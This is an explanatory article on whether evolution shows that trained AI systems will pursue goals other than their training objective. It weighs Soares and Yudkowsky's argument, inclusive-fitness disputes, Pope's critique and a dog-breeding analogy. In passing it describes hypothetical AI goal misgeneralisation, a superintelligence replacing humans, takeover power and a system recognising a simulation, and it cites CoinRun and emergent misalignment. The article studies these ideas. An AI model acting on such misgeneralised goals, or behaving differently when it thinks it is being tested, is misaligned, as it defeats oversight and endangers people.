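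Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Lawfare's summary, training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, but companies will struggle to control what a superintelligent system wants. Similarly, evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, but humans crave ice cream and Doritos. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that the book barely justifies its conclusion that AI systems will have alien preferences however people train them.

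### Which premises does the biology affect?

| Premise | Effect of the biological dispute |
|---|---|
| Selection has a single target | Makes it doubtful, since genes in the same body can spread in conflicting ways |
| The target is inclusive fitness | Makes it unclear, since biologists disagree about how to define an individual's inclusive fitness |
| Organisms come to act as if they maximise inclusive fitness | Leaves it open, but the argument does not need it |
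| Training an AI system resembles natural selection | None, since this depends on how training works |

If anything, the maximisation claim counts against the argument. If humans always acted as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness, evolution would be an example of successful alignment. But biologists who accept the claim usually apply it to populations that have adapted to their surroundings, and "as if" refers to behaviour rather than motives.

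Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction between a system's mesa-objective and its "behavioral objective", the one it appears to pursue. An ape could behave much as if it were maximising inclusive fitness while wanting only food, sex and company. If its surroundings later changed, pursuing what it wanted could stop helping it reproduce. Someone can therefore accept or reject the maximisation claim and still make the argument about AI.

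### What the argument needs

The comparison rests only on the fact that genes spread when their bearers tend to leave more offspring than others. Both sides of the dispute over Hamilton's rule accept this.

Suppose a gene makes people enjoy sweet food. When most sweet food is ripe fruit, people with the gene average 2.2 surviving children and people without it average 2, so the gene spreads. Once shops are full of sweets, people with the gene might average only 1.9 because more of them become ill. The gene still makes people enjoy sweet food, but it no longer helps them reproduce. This example doesn't require additivity, weak selection or a definition of inclusive fitness.

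Helping relatives could in principle make up for having fewer children, but few people who use contraception help their siblings have two extra children for each one they forgo. A man can have more children with little effort by donating to a sperm bank, but most men never do. A gene that made men eager to donate would probably spread, whichever definition of inclusive fitness biologists used.

### Stronger versions need a clearer target

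According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, the book's premise is that evolution optimised humans "purely for reproductive fitness". On this reading, selection applied one exact objective for millions of years and produced creatures that hardly care about it. Developers could then take little reassurance from choosing the right training objective.

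This version treats inclusive fitness as if it were a training objective. Developers can write a scoring rule before training starts and apply it to whatever the system does. Biologists have no comparable rule for an individual's inclusive fitness when fitness effects are not additive, and they can calculate the regression version's B and C only from the outcome of selection. An animal's genes also do not always benefit most from the same behaviour, as the daughter-killing gene on the Y chromosome showed.

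*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* questions whether selection in general favours a larger share of a species' descendants, rather than more descendants. The two can conflict. Suppose ten animals have a gene for fighting and ten do not, and each would have two offspring if nobody fought. Fighting reduces this to 1.5 each for animals with the gene and one each for the others. The animals with the gene have 15 offspring in total instead of 20, but their share of the next generation, which the Price equation tracks, rises from 50% to 60%.

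The distinction matters to people who consider humans an evolutionary success. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* warns against defining peak fitness as anything but "the species currently smiling from on top a giant heap of utility". But a gene that everyone already has does not become more common relative to its alternatives when the population grows. Selection can also make a population less productive, as it did in the synergy game. And an AI system could spread successfully without doing what people wanted.

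Writers also disagree about what is supposed to spread. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* raises the question of whether parents fundamentally care that their children have genomes, and whether moving the children to silicon would destroy almost everything the parents value about them. Most parents would presumably say it would not, which suggests that they do not value genes as such.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that copying DNA is the wrong test, because selection spreads inherited traits rather than DNA molecules. An animal could easily make extra copies of its DNA in every cell, but this would not make it fitter. By this standard, people who want to pass on their traits already want something close to fitness, so humans are "somewhat" aligned with evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also criticises the analogy but calls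 the misalignment "near-total". Writers who largely agree about how people behave can reach such different verdicts because they have no agreed scale for measuring misalignment, which the stronger versions of the argument need.

### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

Some critics reply that fitness was never a target. For example, a breeder who likes pale moths might start with 50 pale moths and 50 dark ones, and let 40 of the pale and 20 of the dark breed. If each moth that breeds has three offspring, pale moths average 2.4 offspring and dark moths 1.2. These averages measure how strongly she favoured pale wings, but her target was the colour. Whichever colour she chose would have had the higher fitness.

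In nature, what selection favours can also change. Soot from factories gave dark peppered moths an advantage over pale ones, and cleaner air later reversed it. On this view, evolution selected humans for particular motives, such as sexual desire and care for children, and most people still have them. The example of evolution would then suggest that AI systems will keep the motives that training gives them.

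One weakness of the comparison with the breeder is that her preference for pale wings came first and determined which moths reproduced, whereas wild populations changed colour because birds could find some moths more easily than others. Survival and reproduction explain why selection switched from one colour to the other, so they are a better candidate for a constant target than either colour. Training can work similarly. A system that learns the board game Go by playing copies of itself earns rewards for different tactics as its opponents improve, but always for winning. This reply is persuasive, though it supports only the loose idea that selection favours genes that spread, not a precise definition of inclusive fitness.

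It is also unclear whether a system that kept its motives would be safe. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* imagines a superintelligence with the psychology of a dog. This superintelligence would still have a dog's affection, but it might replace humans with owners who loved and played with dogs more than any human could.

The same question about motives and their effects applies to the book's example of sucralose, a sweetener without calories. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that evolution's goal, if it had one, was reproduction rather than eating calories. Where food is plentiful, overeating harms health and fertility, so sucralose may bring people closer to that goal. The review accepts that the taste for sucralose would have been hard to predict. But the argument for danger requires preferences that are both surprising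 and harmful, and a surprising preference is not necessarily harmful.

### Does training resemble selection?

Pope's main objection is that evolution and AI training work differently. In human evolution, selection changes genomes slowly, a little each generation, while each brain learns much faster throughout its life. Assuming two updates a second for 20 years, Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generation of selection. In most animals this learning is lost at death. Once human culture could pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

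Pope thinks this explains why human abilities rose so abruptly. He does not expect the same mechanism to cause a sudden leap in AI, because developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting what each has learned. He allows that AI progress could accelerate in other ways, for example if AI systems contributed to AI research.

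Pope also disputes what Soares's analogy shows about goals. Soares treats modern humans as a trained system in new surroundings, but every modern brain does its own learning in those surroundings. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, so a difference between them cannot show how one trained network will behave when its surroundings change.

This separation has exceptions. Many of the first women to take the contraceptive pill, in the 1960s, had grown up without it, so they changed their behaviour within a lifetime. Pope could reply that their brains had learned from pleasure, pain and failed predictions, not from fitness, and that taking the pill was consistent with that learning. His objection is a good reason not to use contraception to estimate how often trained systems will go wrong. But the existence proof still holds, because selection for reproduction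 produced brains that pursue other things.

Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the pace of AI development, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", because the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. That is a fair defence of using evolution as an illustration, but anyone using it as evidence for a forecast would still have to show that the relevant mechanism also operates in AI.

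### A comparison with dogs

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is more like dog breeding than natural selection, because developers and breeders both choose the environment and decide which behaviour to favour. The results with dogs are fairly reassuring. Dogs have a stronger hormonal response to human faces than wolves do and lower resting levels of a stress hormone, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

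Training also has advantages over breeding. It can adjust every parameter in a network after each example, while a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear. A language model can also represent the ideas its developers want it to care about, while a dog's genome doesn't contain the concept of an ideal companion. The essay accepts, though, that a model may understand human welfare without caring about it.

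The comparison is most reassuring about situations that breeders can observe. They can see how a dog behaves around children, but they have never seen how one behaves with the power to take over a country. Developers can't safely give an AI system that power to see what it does, and a capable system might recognise a simulation. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* considers arguments that abilities generalise further than alignment and arguments for the opposite. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act independently rather than under supervision, and it reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

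Researchers no longer have to rely on any of these analogies. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on them to estimating the casualties of a current war from the average for past wars, when even poor evidence about the current war would be more useful. It accepts only that selecting for one thing can produce something with a different goal, and the CoinRun agent is direct evidence of this in AI.

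Experiments can also reveal behaviour that no one would expect from the analogies. Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that recent rewards do not usually change people's personalities and values so dramatically, and suggests that the difference may come from how training updates a network.
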